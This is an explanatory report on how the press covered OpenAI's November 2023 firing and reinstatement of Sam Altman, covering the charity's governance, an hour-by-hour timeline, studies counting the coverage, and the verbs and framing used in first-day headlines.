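# Real-time news coverage of OpenAI's firing and reinstatement of Sam Altman, November 2023

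## The five days and OpenAI's unusual board

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. At midday Pacific time on Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. This report calls that period "the five days".

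Reporters followed the affair almost hour by hour, relying mostly on posts on X (formerly Twitter), leaked memos and unnamed sources. The directors gave one short reason in public and then said almost nothing more, so each outlet had to decide for itself whether a company had thrown out its founder or a charity's trustees had done their job. Both readings were possible because OpenAI was not governed like other companies.

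### A charity that ran a company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can reason the way humans do, benefits everyone. By 2019 its leaders had realised that the research would cost far more than gifts and grants could cover, so they created an unusual for-profit subsidiary. Its investors could earn only up to a fixed cap, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

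The investors did not get control in exchange. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), by three specialists in nonprofit law, describes how the arrangement worked. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., owned OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner (the partner in charge) of OpenAI LP, where outside investors and employees held their capped stakes. OpenAI GP LLC also managed OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft had its 49 per cent stake. The charity's board therefore controlled all of these companies, and its members owed their duty to the charity's purposes. In the operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit and advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

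Microsoft had accepted these terms. It had committed about $13 billion and had no seat on the board, Confino (2023) reported in Fortune on the Monday, in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Confino pointed out that shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors, but OpenAI's could not. Microsoft did have another kind of leverage, because OpenAI ran its systems on Microsoft's computers. Synthedia's *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed* (2023), a newsletter post that credited each outlet for its scoops, relayed a Semafor report that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of a $10 billion investment as cash and that most of it was computing credits. Employees also had money at stake, because investors led by Thrive Capital were weeks away from a tender offer for their shares that valued the company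 at about $86 billion.

OpenAI's bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove a director, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, which described the board as answerable only to itself. The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023.

Aprill and colleagues wrote that the coverage focused on "the wrong actor" and should have centred on the nonprofit instead of Altman. That is a little harsh, since Confino and The Economist both explained the structure before the affair was over. But even Confino framed an explainer about the charity from the investors' side, with a headline naming Microsoft as the party whose permission the board had not needed. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new structure in which a nonprofit foundation still controls the business, but investors now hold ordinary shares (OpenAI,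 *Our structure*).

### Six directors, four votes

On the morning of 17 November, three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (president and chair of the board) and Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

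Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted for the dismissal. They were four of the six directors, a majority, so under the bylaws they needed nobody else, and they did not invite Brockman, the board's chair, to take part. The board published no tally, but readers could work out the vote that night. The public notice listed those four as the remaining directors, and Brockman wrote on X that the whole board except him had been on the video call at which Sutskever told Altman the news. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed that post in full. McCauley's part in the vote came up again in 2026, when a jury watched her deposition in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

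### The board statement

On Friday, OpenAI (2023) posted a notice on its website under the bland heading "OpenAI announces leadership transition". The board gave its reason in one sentence, saying that after a review it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its work. The directors added that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Most of the rest praised Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they had made interim chief executive, and restated the mission.

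The directors did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, and they gave no examples or dates. They said the board had conducted a review, but not how long it took or whether it involved money, safety or personal conduct. They also did not explain why Brockman had to give up the chair but could stay on as president. They wrote that Altman "will depart" and did not use the word "fired".

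*ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023), an Associated Press (AP) story published by Michigan Public, reported that OpenAI declined to answer questions about Altman's alleged lack of candour. Unnamed people soon gave reasons for the firing, mainly a dispute over how fast to turn research into products. In 2026 Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The directors published none of this during the five days.

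### What happened when

Most of the clock times come from Brockman's post and *OpenAI*, a compilation of facts that the blogger thezvi wrote while the fight was still going on. The compilation uses Eastern time, three hours ahead of Pacific. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) and a New York Times explainer, preserved in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), give day-by-day accounts that fill most of the gaps.

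| Pacific time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 16 Nov, night | Sutskever texts Altman to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. Murati learns that she will take over. | Axios |
| Fri 17 Nov, noon | Sutskever tells Altman on a video call that the board is firing him. | Axios |
| Fri, 12:23 p.m. | Sutskever sends Brockman a link to a second call, and tells him there that he has lost his board seat but keeps his job. | Axios |
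| Fri, 12:28 p.m. | OpenAI publishes the board statement. Microsoft has had about a minute's warning. | thezvi |
| Fri, by 5:41 p.m. | Brockman resigns. | Michigan Public |
| Sat 18 and Sun 19 Nov, 5 p.m. | Two deadlines for the directors to resign pass without a deal. | thezvi |
| Sun 19 Nov, evening | The board names Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. | Ohio Chamber of Commerce |
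| Sun, 11:53 p.m. | Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research team there. | thezvi |
| Mon 20 Nov, 5:15 a.m. | Sutskever posts that he deeply regrets his part in the board's actions. | thezvi |
| Mon 20 Nov | Employees send the staff letter. | Axios |
| Tue 21 Nov, just after 10 p.m. | OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return. | Axios |
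| Wed 29 Nov | Altman formally returns as chief executive. | Axios |

The weekend is the hardest part to follow because the talks nearly succeeded and outlets reported outcomes before they were settled. On Saturday, according to a running summary in Fortune (2023), The Verge reported that the directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back, but had then "waffled" past the first deadline. That night OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff in a memo that the company was optimistic. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's pass. The two sides disagreed over who would replace the directors and whether the outgoing board would have to clear him of wrongdoing. That evening Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return. Synthedia then reported that the talks had broken down and "there will be no return". On 22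 November it added a note near the top of the post saying that Altman would return after all.

Shear's appointment came before Microsoft's offer, though timelines disagree about the order. Axios listed the offer under 19 November and Shear under 20 November. A Reuters timeline on the site of the Irish broadcaster RTÉ put both on 20 November, with Microsoft first. The New York Times explainer puts Shear first, and Nadella's own post confirms this, since he wrote that he looked forward to getting to know Shear. The order matters because if Microsoft had moved first, the directors would seem to have been scrambling to fill a vacancy. In fact, they had already refused to resign and picked their own chief executive, and Microsoft made its offer in response.

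The staff letter followed within hours. Its signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, was twelfth, so he was demanding his own resignation. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

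Tuesday's agreement was a compromise in which Altman got his job back but not his board seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) noted that the deal also provided for an independent investigation. When OpenAI confirmed the return a week later, it added that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer at board meetings.

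### Why the return has two dates

OpenAI announced the agreement just after 10 p.m. on Tuesday in California, which was past 1 a.m. on Wednesday 22 November in New York and past 7 a.m. in Berlin. Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) used Californian time and wrote "late Tuesday night". *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), from the German public broadcaster DW, gives the date as Wednesday. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, dated the same post to "early Wednesday morning" in an article that Fortune stamped 1:51 a.m. Eastern, or 10:51 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco. All three are correct, and time zones probably also explain the Reuters timeline's date for Shear's appointment. Comparing how fast outlets reacted requires converting the times first, because otherwise a European report can look a day slower than an American one published in the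 same hour.

### Storylines and frames

A storyline is the plot that a report gives to events. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), a first-day article from a technology news site, sets one up in the first two words of its headline. "AI coup" implies plotters and a fallen ruler, although the rest of the headline gives the board's stated reason for firing Altman. The firing was not a coup under the bylaws, because the directors had the power they used. When employees also called it a coup, Sutskever offered a different storyline. In remarks that thezvi quoted, he said he could see why people chose the word but disagreed, and that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

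A report's frame is the choice of what to put first and what to leave out, which suggests to readers how to understand and judge the event. For example, two outlets ran nearly the same AP story under different headlines. Michigan Public's version, last updated on Friday evening, has OpenAI firing Altman "for lack of candor". Fortune published its version on Saturday morning as *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). Both open with the same sentence about a review that found Altman less than candid, but Fortune's headline draws on a short added passage from Brockman's post and questions the board's conduct instead of Altman's. Leading on the post was a normal news decision because it was the newer material. However, Brockman had written that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", and the phrase "going rogue" doesn't appear in his post.

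The evidence about the coverage is mostly the journalism itself: first-day headlines, anonymously sourced reports, portraits of the main figures, business news and columns. Article counts indicate the scale of the coverage, and saved versions of online articles show what editors changed and when. Sworn testimony and investigations came months or years later, so readers can now compare that week's reporting with what the participants have since said under oath.

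## Counts of the coverage and systematic studies

According to the GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*, a short post from 2024, that year's largest burst of cable news coverage of OpenAI or Altman came when the board forced him out. GDELT monitors news media around the world, and its television counts draw on the Internet Archive's recordings of US channels.

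The text of the post gives no figure for the burst, so it supports little more than a ranking. The GDELT Project's *How Are Business Television News Channels Covering Bitcoin & Crypto?* (2024) uses the project's usual measure, the percentage of a channel's daily airtime, in 15-second blocks, that mentions a term. A channel that broadcasts round the clock fills 5,760 blocks a day, so 1 per cent would be about 14 minutes. A block in which a presenter explains the charity's bylaws counts the same as one in which a guest jokes about Altman.

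Business channels mentioned the company and its chief executive more than general news channels did, although Fox Business and CNN were almost level. That suggests the gap came mostly from other business channels, such as CNBC and Bloomberg. The comparison covers the whole year, and business channels had led in coverage of OpenAI since well before November, so their lead would be expected even without the firing and does not show that television treated it as a business story. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* found CNBC ahead of every other channel in the chatbot's first six months. In the GDELT Project's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels*, one CNBC programme, Squawk on the Street, accounted for 11.6 per cent of all mentions across six channels.

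By April 2024 OpenAI had "largely faded from television news", according to the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024).

### AI news before the firing

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the best baseline for the written press. It covers 5,846 articles that mention AI, collected from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the abstract describes the rise as tenfold.

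They then ran the sentences that mention AI through software that labels "semantic frames". In linguistics, a semantic frame is the type of situation that a word calls up, such as a warning, a theft or a person in charge, and it is much narrower than a news frame. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two people also read 400 sentences that contained such frames, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI itself was the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds by either reader's count.

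The frame for leaders also grew, from roughly 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of all labels. Ryazanov and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about Altman "emerging as the tech titan of the AI age", so at least one outlet had described him in grand terms months before newspapers ran their portraits of him in November. Artificial general intelligence, the subject of OpenAI's mission and so of the directors' legal duty, appeared in only about 1.9 per cent of articles both before and after the launch. Readers of these sites had therefore read a lot about AI's dangers and its famous bosses, but very little about AGI.

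The sample leaves out paywalled papers such as The New York Times and The Washington Post, which did much of the original reporting on the firing, and it ends on 31 May 2023. A narrower count also suggests that OpenAI quickly became a familiar name in headlines. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) ranked the words in headlines about AI and ChatGPT from late November 2022 to late March 2023. Google appeared 476 times, Microsoft 441 and OpenAI 216, which put OpenAI twentieth. No person's name was in the top thirty.

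Judging the tone of the coverage also requires a baseline. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to judge the sentiment of articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33.1 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, against 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were more negative, at 40.8 per cent. A negative American article about OpenAI in November 2023 is therefore weak evidence of hostility to the board or to Altman. The study covers January 2022 to September 2024 but doesn't separately analyse the five days between Altman's firing and reinstatement.

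### News studies that include the affair

Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of the news articles from the five days, meaning a study that gathers every article meeting a fixed rule and codes each one in the same way. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a large content analysis, but its collection stops on 18 November 2023, the day after the dismissal. It covers 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets and classes 66 per cent as neutral and 28 per cent as positive. The positive share is weaker evidence of favourable news coverage than it looks, because about one item in eight came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases.

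The closest thing to a systematic count of the coverage is a study from Brazil, Hernandes and Corsi's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024). They collected 3,560 articles published by 13 popular outlets between July 2023 and February 2024, and used software to sort them into topics by the words they share. The topic of Altman's ousting and return held 143 articles, or 4 per cent of the total, and a second sorting method put 112 articles in a similar group. By comparison, the first method put 85 articles under the Hollywood strikes and 290 under elections and regulation.

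The researchers read the ten most typical articles in each topic and then grouped the topics under four headings. They put the Altman affair under Economy, with share prices and AI at work, rather than under Society, with regulation and deepfakes. This grouping reflects their judgement, not the newspaper sections that ran the stories. The first method's five most characteristic words for the affair included the Portuguese stems for "Altman", "OpenAI", "company" and "Musk", and the second method's included "Microsoft". Neither list includes the word for a board of directors. Five words per topic are weak evidence that Brazilian journalists ignored the board, but the lists are consistent with coverage focused on Altman and OpenAI. Altman was also the person named most often in the 3,560 articles, with 1,070 mentions to Elon Musk's 798.

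Hernandes and Corsi found an average of 14.7 articles about AI per day and four days far outside the normal range, none of them caused by the firing. The causes were Google's launch of its Bard chatbot in Brazil, a jump in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, and, on two days, new rules on AI in elections. The way they chose articles may partly explain this. They kept only those that gave the phrase "artificial intelligence" enough weight or had AI in the title, and a story about a boardroom fight could easily use the phrase once and be excluded. Their count of 143 is therefore probably too low. Some of the articles they kept are also second-hand American reporting, since Brazilian outlets license articles from The New York Times and summarise others.

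### Posts on LinkedIn and X

Stanusch and Rogers (2026), media researchers at the University of Amsterdam, studied the affair through social media, not news coverage, in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*. They wanted to know how people in and around the AI industry talked about the technology's future when many people were posting about it.

The researchers collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and about 1,700 from X. On LinkedIn, they opened a new account in mid-December 2023 and searched for Altman's name, the hashtag and posts that tagged him, limiting the results to the past month. (One table in the article says the period ran to 14 January, which conflicts with the date of the search.) X had closed off researchers' access to its data earlier in the year, so they collected posts there from selected accounts instead of using search terms. They ran Google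 searches for "AI research", "AI justice", "AI safety", "AI ethics", "AI risk" and "AI harms", and listed 101 organisations' websites from the results. They then looked for three staff members with X accounts at each organisation and, in the first week of January 2024, copied everything those accounts had posted since 16 November. Only about 280 of the posts mentioned Altman or OpenAI.

Next they mapped the posts as networks, linking LinkedIn hashtags that appeared together and X accounts that reposted one another, and read a selection from each cluster closely. On LinkedIn they read ten posts from each major cluster, plus the 50 posts tagging Altman that drew the most likes, comments and reposts. On X they read the four most liked posts from each of the two most prominent accounts in a cluster. They noted the keywords, worked out which people and issues the keywords stood for, and then named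 the broader themes, without setting categories in advance. They call these themes "imaginaries", meaning shared pictures of what a technology is for and where it is heading.

One theme on LinkedIn was what Stanusch and Rogers call techno-hagiography, writing about technologists as if they were saints. Posts described Altman as a lone genius, a visionary and a hero who returned victorious after his expulsion. Stanusch and Rogers paraphrase one post as portraying him as a "Tech Hercules". A second theme was the coming of artificial general intelligence, including much speculation about an OpenAI algorithm known as "Q". In a third, people agreed that AI needed governing but doubted that governments were competent to do it, and thought the industry should regulate itself. Stanusch and Rogers argue that these themes help the industry, because talk of a grand future draws attention away from present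 harms and talk of self-regulation weakens outside criticism. Many other posts used the news to sell a course or advertise the writer's skills.

They found some of the same themes on X, but also more opposition. Some users called for governments to intervene and distrusted the companies' promises to regulate themselves. Others objected that white men held most of the power in the industry, and accused OpenAI's management of ignoring posts in which one of its research leaders called for the annihilation of Palestinians.

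It is hard to say how much of that contrast is due to the platforms. Anyone who tags Altman on a career networking site is likely to admire him, or at least to want his attention. The X accounts belonged to people at organisations found by searching for words like "justice" and "harms", and those people were likely to be critical whatever had happened at OpenAI. A search for Altman's name on X might have turned up as many admirers as LinkedIn did.

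Stanusch and Rogers acknowledge most of their study's limits. The platforms rank posts in ways outsiders can't inspect, other starting points would have produced other data, and the sample leans towards English and richer countries. They paraphrased posts to protect people's privacy, so readers don't see the original wording, and they claim to offer only a "snapshot". They also give no figure for how many posts cast Altman as a hero, so their finding that this theme was prominent doesn't mean that most people wrote this way.

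The dates of the posts matter even more for anyone interested in the news coverage. The X posts span more than seven weeks, including the five days of the affair, and the LinkedIn search came three weeks after Altman's return. Posts about his victorious return must have been written after it, so they can't show whether people saw him as a hero on the Saturday, when nobody knew how the affair would end. The study also doesn't trace whether people got that idea from journalists.

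*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot and found that mentions of Altman were mostly about the 2023 firing. The researchers left them out of their categories of societal impact.

### What the numbers leave open

All of these counts are rough measures of attention, and they can mislead about slant. Michigan Public and Fortune, for instance, ran nearly the same AP story under headlines that focused on opposite sides. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 full or near duplicates before they began, which is sensible for a study of how people write about AI. That rule might well remove one of the two articles, and with it the difference in headlines. If both stayed in, they would count as two reports even though the AP had done most of the reporting.

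Article counts also don't measure accuracy, since a Sunday-night article saying Altman would not return adds as much to the total as a correct one from Tuesday. Nor do they show whether the coverage helped to bring the directors down. Coverage grew while the directors' position was collapsing, and each could have contributed to the other. Separating the two effects would require knowing what the directors, employees and investors were reading and whether it changed what they did.

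Because there is no content analysis, most of what anyone can say about the coverage has to come from reading individual articles. These are good evidence of what a particular outlet published, at what hour, and whom it blamed, but poor evidence for claims about most outlets. The articles that are easy to find are the famous, free or archived ones, and they are mostly American.

Someone could still do the study properly, with a fixed list of outlets, the original version of every article from the Friday to the Tuesday, and two readers who code each article separately. Sorting articles by subject would be easier than judging how they portray people. When Xian and colleagues sorted by subject, their agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In the ChatGPT baseline study, the two readers agreed on more than 75 per cent of sentences about danger, but on only 60 to 65 per cent when judging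 how far a sentence made AI sound human. Deciding whether an article makes the board the villain is probably closer to the second task.

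## First-day headlines and opening paragraphs

The board titled its notice as a "leadership transition" and wrote beneath the title that Altman "departs the company". None of the headlines compared here kept that wording. Reporters wrote "fired", "ousted" or "pushed out", and had to decide how much of the board's sentence about candour to include.

Few of the earliest reports survive in their original form. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI ousts CEO Sam Altman* (Dastin, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the Reuters story, is stamped 20:41 on a British finance site, or 12:41 p.m. in San Francisco, thirteen minutes after the notice appeared. Fortune's *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) is stamped 12:40 p.m. Pacific. But both articles mention Brockman's resignation, which came hours later, so editors must have kept adding to them without changing the time stamps. The archive of Techmeme, which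 lists the leading technology headlines, shows which headlines were running at a given hour, but not the text of the articles at that time.

Some other first reports are available as republished copies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman, the face of the AI boom* (2023) carries the AP text. *AI boss Sam Altman ousted after board loses confidence* (2023), from the New Zealand public broadcaster RNZ, is a BBC story. It is dated Saturday, though it was still 7:05 p.m. on Friday in San Francisco. Outlets that republish a story often write their own headline, so RNZ's may not be the BBC's. *Sam Altman fired as CEO of OpenAI*, on the discussion site Slashdot, passes on the Verge's report, and a blog reposted the New York Times story, *OpenAI’s Board Pushes Out Sam Altman, Its High-Profile C.E.O* (2023). Axios' *Sam Altman ousted as CEO of ChatGPT parent OpenAI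 in surprise move* (2023) and the entertainment news site TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* are on the outlets' own pages.

| Outlet | Headline verb | Its subject | How the opening treats the board's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | "pushes out" | The board | Leaves the accusation for the third paragraph |
| AP, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | "fires" | OpenAI | Quotes the accusation as something a review "found" |
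| Reuters, by Dastin and colleagues | "ousts" | OpenAI | Gives no reason until the third paragraph, which adds "without elaborating" |
| BBC, on RNZ | "ousted" | Altman | Repeats the loss of confidence and leaves candour for the second sentence |
| The Verge, on Slashdot | "fired" | Altman | Slashdot's summary makes "fired" the company's announcement, then quotes the board at length |
| Fortune, by Robison | "is out" | Altman | Quotes the accusation as something the company "claimed" |
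| Axios | "ousted" | Altman | Softens the verb to "will leave", then quotes the accusation as "suggesting he was fired" |
| TheWrap | "quits" | Brockman | Says OpenAI fired Altman and quotes the accusation |

An outlet's choice of verb is weak evidence of its attitude. AP had "fires" in the headline and "pushed out" in the first sentence, while Reuters had "ousts" in the headline and "fired" in the first sentence. These differences mostly reflect editors' dislike of repeating a word. The contrast is sharpest in SiliconANGLE, which had "AI coup" in the headline but wrote in its opening sentence that Altman "will step down". The article is stamped Friday but includes Saturday's news, so "AI coup" may not have been in the original headline.

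The headlines' grammatical subjects are a little more informative. Only The New York Times made the board the subject. AP and Reuters used OpenAI, a natural shorthand because most readers knew the company's name and few had heard of its directors. But nearly everyone who worked at OpenAI learned of the decision when the public did or shortly before, and the AP and Reuters headlines didn't show that a charity's trustees had overruled the company's management.

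Most opening paragraphs quoted "not consistently candid" exactly but differed in the words around it. Saying that a review "found" something suggests an inquiry with evidence, while saying that a company "claimed" it leaves open that the company may be wrong. Reporters who wrote "found" had seen no more evidence than those who wrote "claimed".

### "Allegedly lying"

The Guardian's headline went further than any other in the table, reporting that OpenAI fired Altman for "allegedly lying" to the board. "Allegedly" leaves open whether he lied, but it implies that somebody had accused him of lying, and nobody had done so publicly by Friday afternoon. The directors had written that he was not consistently candid. A chief executive can fail to be candid by leaving things out or telling the board late, without saying anything false.

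The headline in Boing Boing (2023), a culture and technology blog, said OpenAI had fired Altman "for lying", without even an "allegedly". The post said the board's statement accused him of having lied "about something". It then quoted the statement, which does not use the word "lie" in any form, and added that there were no credible facts yet.

The Guardian's reading is plausible. Directors rarely criticise a departing chief executive in public, and "not consistently candid" is about as close to "he lied to us" as a board is likely to come. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), a post on John Gruber's technology blog, called the statement "absolutely scathing" by corporate standards. Sutskever's testimony in 2026 about a "consistent pattern of lying" also suggests that the headline matched what at least one director thought. But the Guardian's editors could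 not have known that, and they presented a good guess about what the board meant as what the board had alleged. AP's "for lack of candor" took no more space and stayed much closer to the statement.

### What people suspected on Friday

Gruber's title also used a phrase that the board had not. Firing someone "for cause" normally means firing them for misconduct. Gruber reported widespread speculation about a scandal. In *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, a post on another technology blog, Tsai (2023) thought it sounded as if there was "something really bad" and wondered whether Brockman was involved too.

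Newcomer, a newsletter on start-ups and venture capital, told readers that this wasn't Altman's "first awkward departure". It reprinted part of its 2021 story on how little attention the business press gave to Altman's changes of title at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he had led. It also reported that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning. These were reasonable things to look into when the board had given no particulars, but they weren't evidence about the dismissal.

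The first reports were not hostile to Altman. RNZ, Robison, and Dastin and colleagues all quoted former Google head Eric Schmidt calling Altman "a hero of mine". AP quoted a 2014 tribute in which Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham described Altman as "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent". (AP also disclosed its licensing agreement with OpenAI.) The closest AP's story came to supporting the directors was an analyst's guess that the firing was about "issues with the individual in question", not the technology or the business.

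The typical Friday report therefore put the board's accusation at the top and Altman's admirers further down. The directors said nothing more after their one statement, while Altman's friends kept talking, and by Saturday many reports led with the friends.

The BBC's *Sam Altman*, an analysis written once Brockman's story was out, is halfway between the two. The writer reads the board's statement as suggesting that Altman had told the directors something, or failed to, and "somehow he's been caught out". The writer finds no good evidence for the usual causes of a chief executive's fall, such as a toxic workplace, money trouble or faulty technology. By the end, the writer thinks it "safe to assume he genuinely had no idea what was coming" and turns to why four people acted so quickly.

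### Brockman's account of the calls

The main development between the two readings was Brockman's post on Friday night, which gave reporters an account with specific times. The board had offered nothing comparable, and Axios said the post mattered because of OpenAI's silence.

Outlets differed in how carefully they handled Brockman's account. Axios put "according to OpenAI's ex-president" in its headline. Reuters referred to "Brockman's claims" and noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to them. Fortune's "going rogue" headline was the least careful. On Saturday afternoon, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023), also in Fortune, stated without attribution that Altman "was totally blindsided."

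Other reporting supported the claim that the firing was a surprise. The New York Times, in a passage Gruber quoted, described Altman speaking at an event in Oakland on Thursday evening about how OpenAI would keep working with artists. Reuters reported that he seemed relaxed and left at 7:30 p.m., when the organiser said he had another meeting.

But surprise has no bearing on whether Altman misled the directors, since a board that has stopped believing its chief executive has an obvious reason not to warn him. Brockman, who had just lost his own seat on the board, didn't mention the accusation in his post, and he wrote that he and Altman were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". The post is strong evidence that the directors acted abruptly. Many readers probably also took it to show that the directors were wrong, which it cannot do.

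The journalist Kara Swisher's posts that night show how sympathy for Altman could form before much was known. According to SiliconANGLE, Swisher had heard that the directors who voted against Altman found him "manipulative and headstrong", one of the few details anyone had offered about their complaint. She commented that he sounded like "a typical SV [Silicon Valley] CEO" and that the board's conduct looked "cloddish" unless it could show it had warned him. It was fair to ask for specifics, but she had reported the board's grievance and used it against the board in the same post.

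### The facts that came out on Saturday

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave the best reason to drop Friday's suspicions in a memo telling staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), a running summary for Fortune, listed the memo among Saturday morning's developments and credited Axios with the report. If Lightcap was well informed, the memo ruled out most of the theories in circulation, including the one about money.

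Lightcap then attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", a gentler description of nearly the same thing the board had alleged. The memo made a hidden financial scandal much less likely, but it did not rebut the accusation about candour.

Three senior researchers had also resigned by then, according to The Information, and investors were pressing for Altman's return. The resignations were good evidence that colleagues trusted him, or at least preferred him to the board. The reported talks about reinstating him were stronger evidence in his favor, since directors with proof of something serious would be unlikely to consider taking him back. But heavy pressure from the people who controlled OpenAI's money and computers could alone explain the talks.

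On Saturday, reporters therefore had good reason to write that the firing was sudden, that it did not seem to involve a crime, and that important people wanted it reversed. They had no new evidence on whether Altman had been honest with the board. Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote that the board had fired him for "the unexplained sin" of not being consistently candid. They were right that the board had not explained the charge, but the word "sin" was mockery. On Friday, many writers had assumed that such a harsh statement must have a scandal behind it. A day later, the board's failure to name one counted against the directors, although they had said nothing new.

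### How "coup" spread

Talk of a "coup" began inside OpenAI. At a staff meeting on Friday afternoon, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript that The Information obtained. Late that night Ron Conway, a well-known start-up investor, called it "a Board coup" on X and described it as "shocking" and "irresponsible".

The next day, the technology news site Ars Technica adopted the word "coup" as its own description, in the headline "Details emerge of surprise board coup that ousted CEO Sam Altman at OpenAI". Willison (2023), a programmer who recommended the article on his blog as the best short summary so far, did not use the word. He wrote that the board of "the non-profit in control of OpenAI" had fired its chief executive, wording that lets a newcomer see who was in charge.

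Others were more careful with the word "coup" that weekend. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, a digest of the Ars Technica story, referred to "charges" of a coup, in quotation marks. Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote "as some have described it", and the headline on Oreskovic's summary kept the quotation marks. By Monday the quotation marks were disappearing. Wired, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*, described Sutskever as the man people blamed for coordinating "the boardroom coup against Altman", attributing the blame to others but using "coup" as plain description. Writers also called Microsoft's hiring of Altman a coup, in the sense of a clever stroke.

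The directors had used a power that the bylaws gave them, and the staff who asked on Friday whether the firing was a coup had a direct interest in the answer. An outlet that printed "coup" without quotation marks took the staff's side on the main point in dispute, whether or not its editors meant to. The word is arguably acceptable as loose English for a sudden removal planned in secret, and business news has used it that way for years.

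### Steve Jobs and Apple

Conway had said there had been no such coup since Apple's board pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. Ashlee Vance, a Bloomberg writer, made the same comparison on X but thought OpenAI's case was stranger, as though Apple had fired Jobs after the iPhone became a huge success. *Why this Sam Altman/OpenAI drama is just getting started*, in the business newsletter The Hustle, joked that "everyone immediately invoked" Jobs.

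Comparing Altman with Steve Jobs implies that the directors have made a famous mistake and that Altman will return, because readers know that Jobs came back to Apple in 1997 and the company became enormously valuable. Lichtenberg and Ivanova described the firing as a "Steve Jobs: Act One" moment and wrote that a second act was "sure to follow". They were right about his return, which came within four days.

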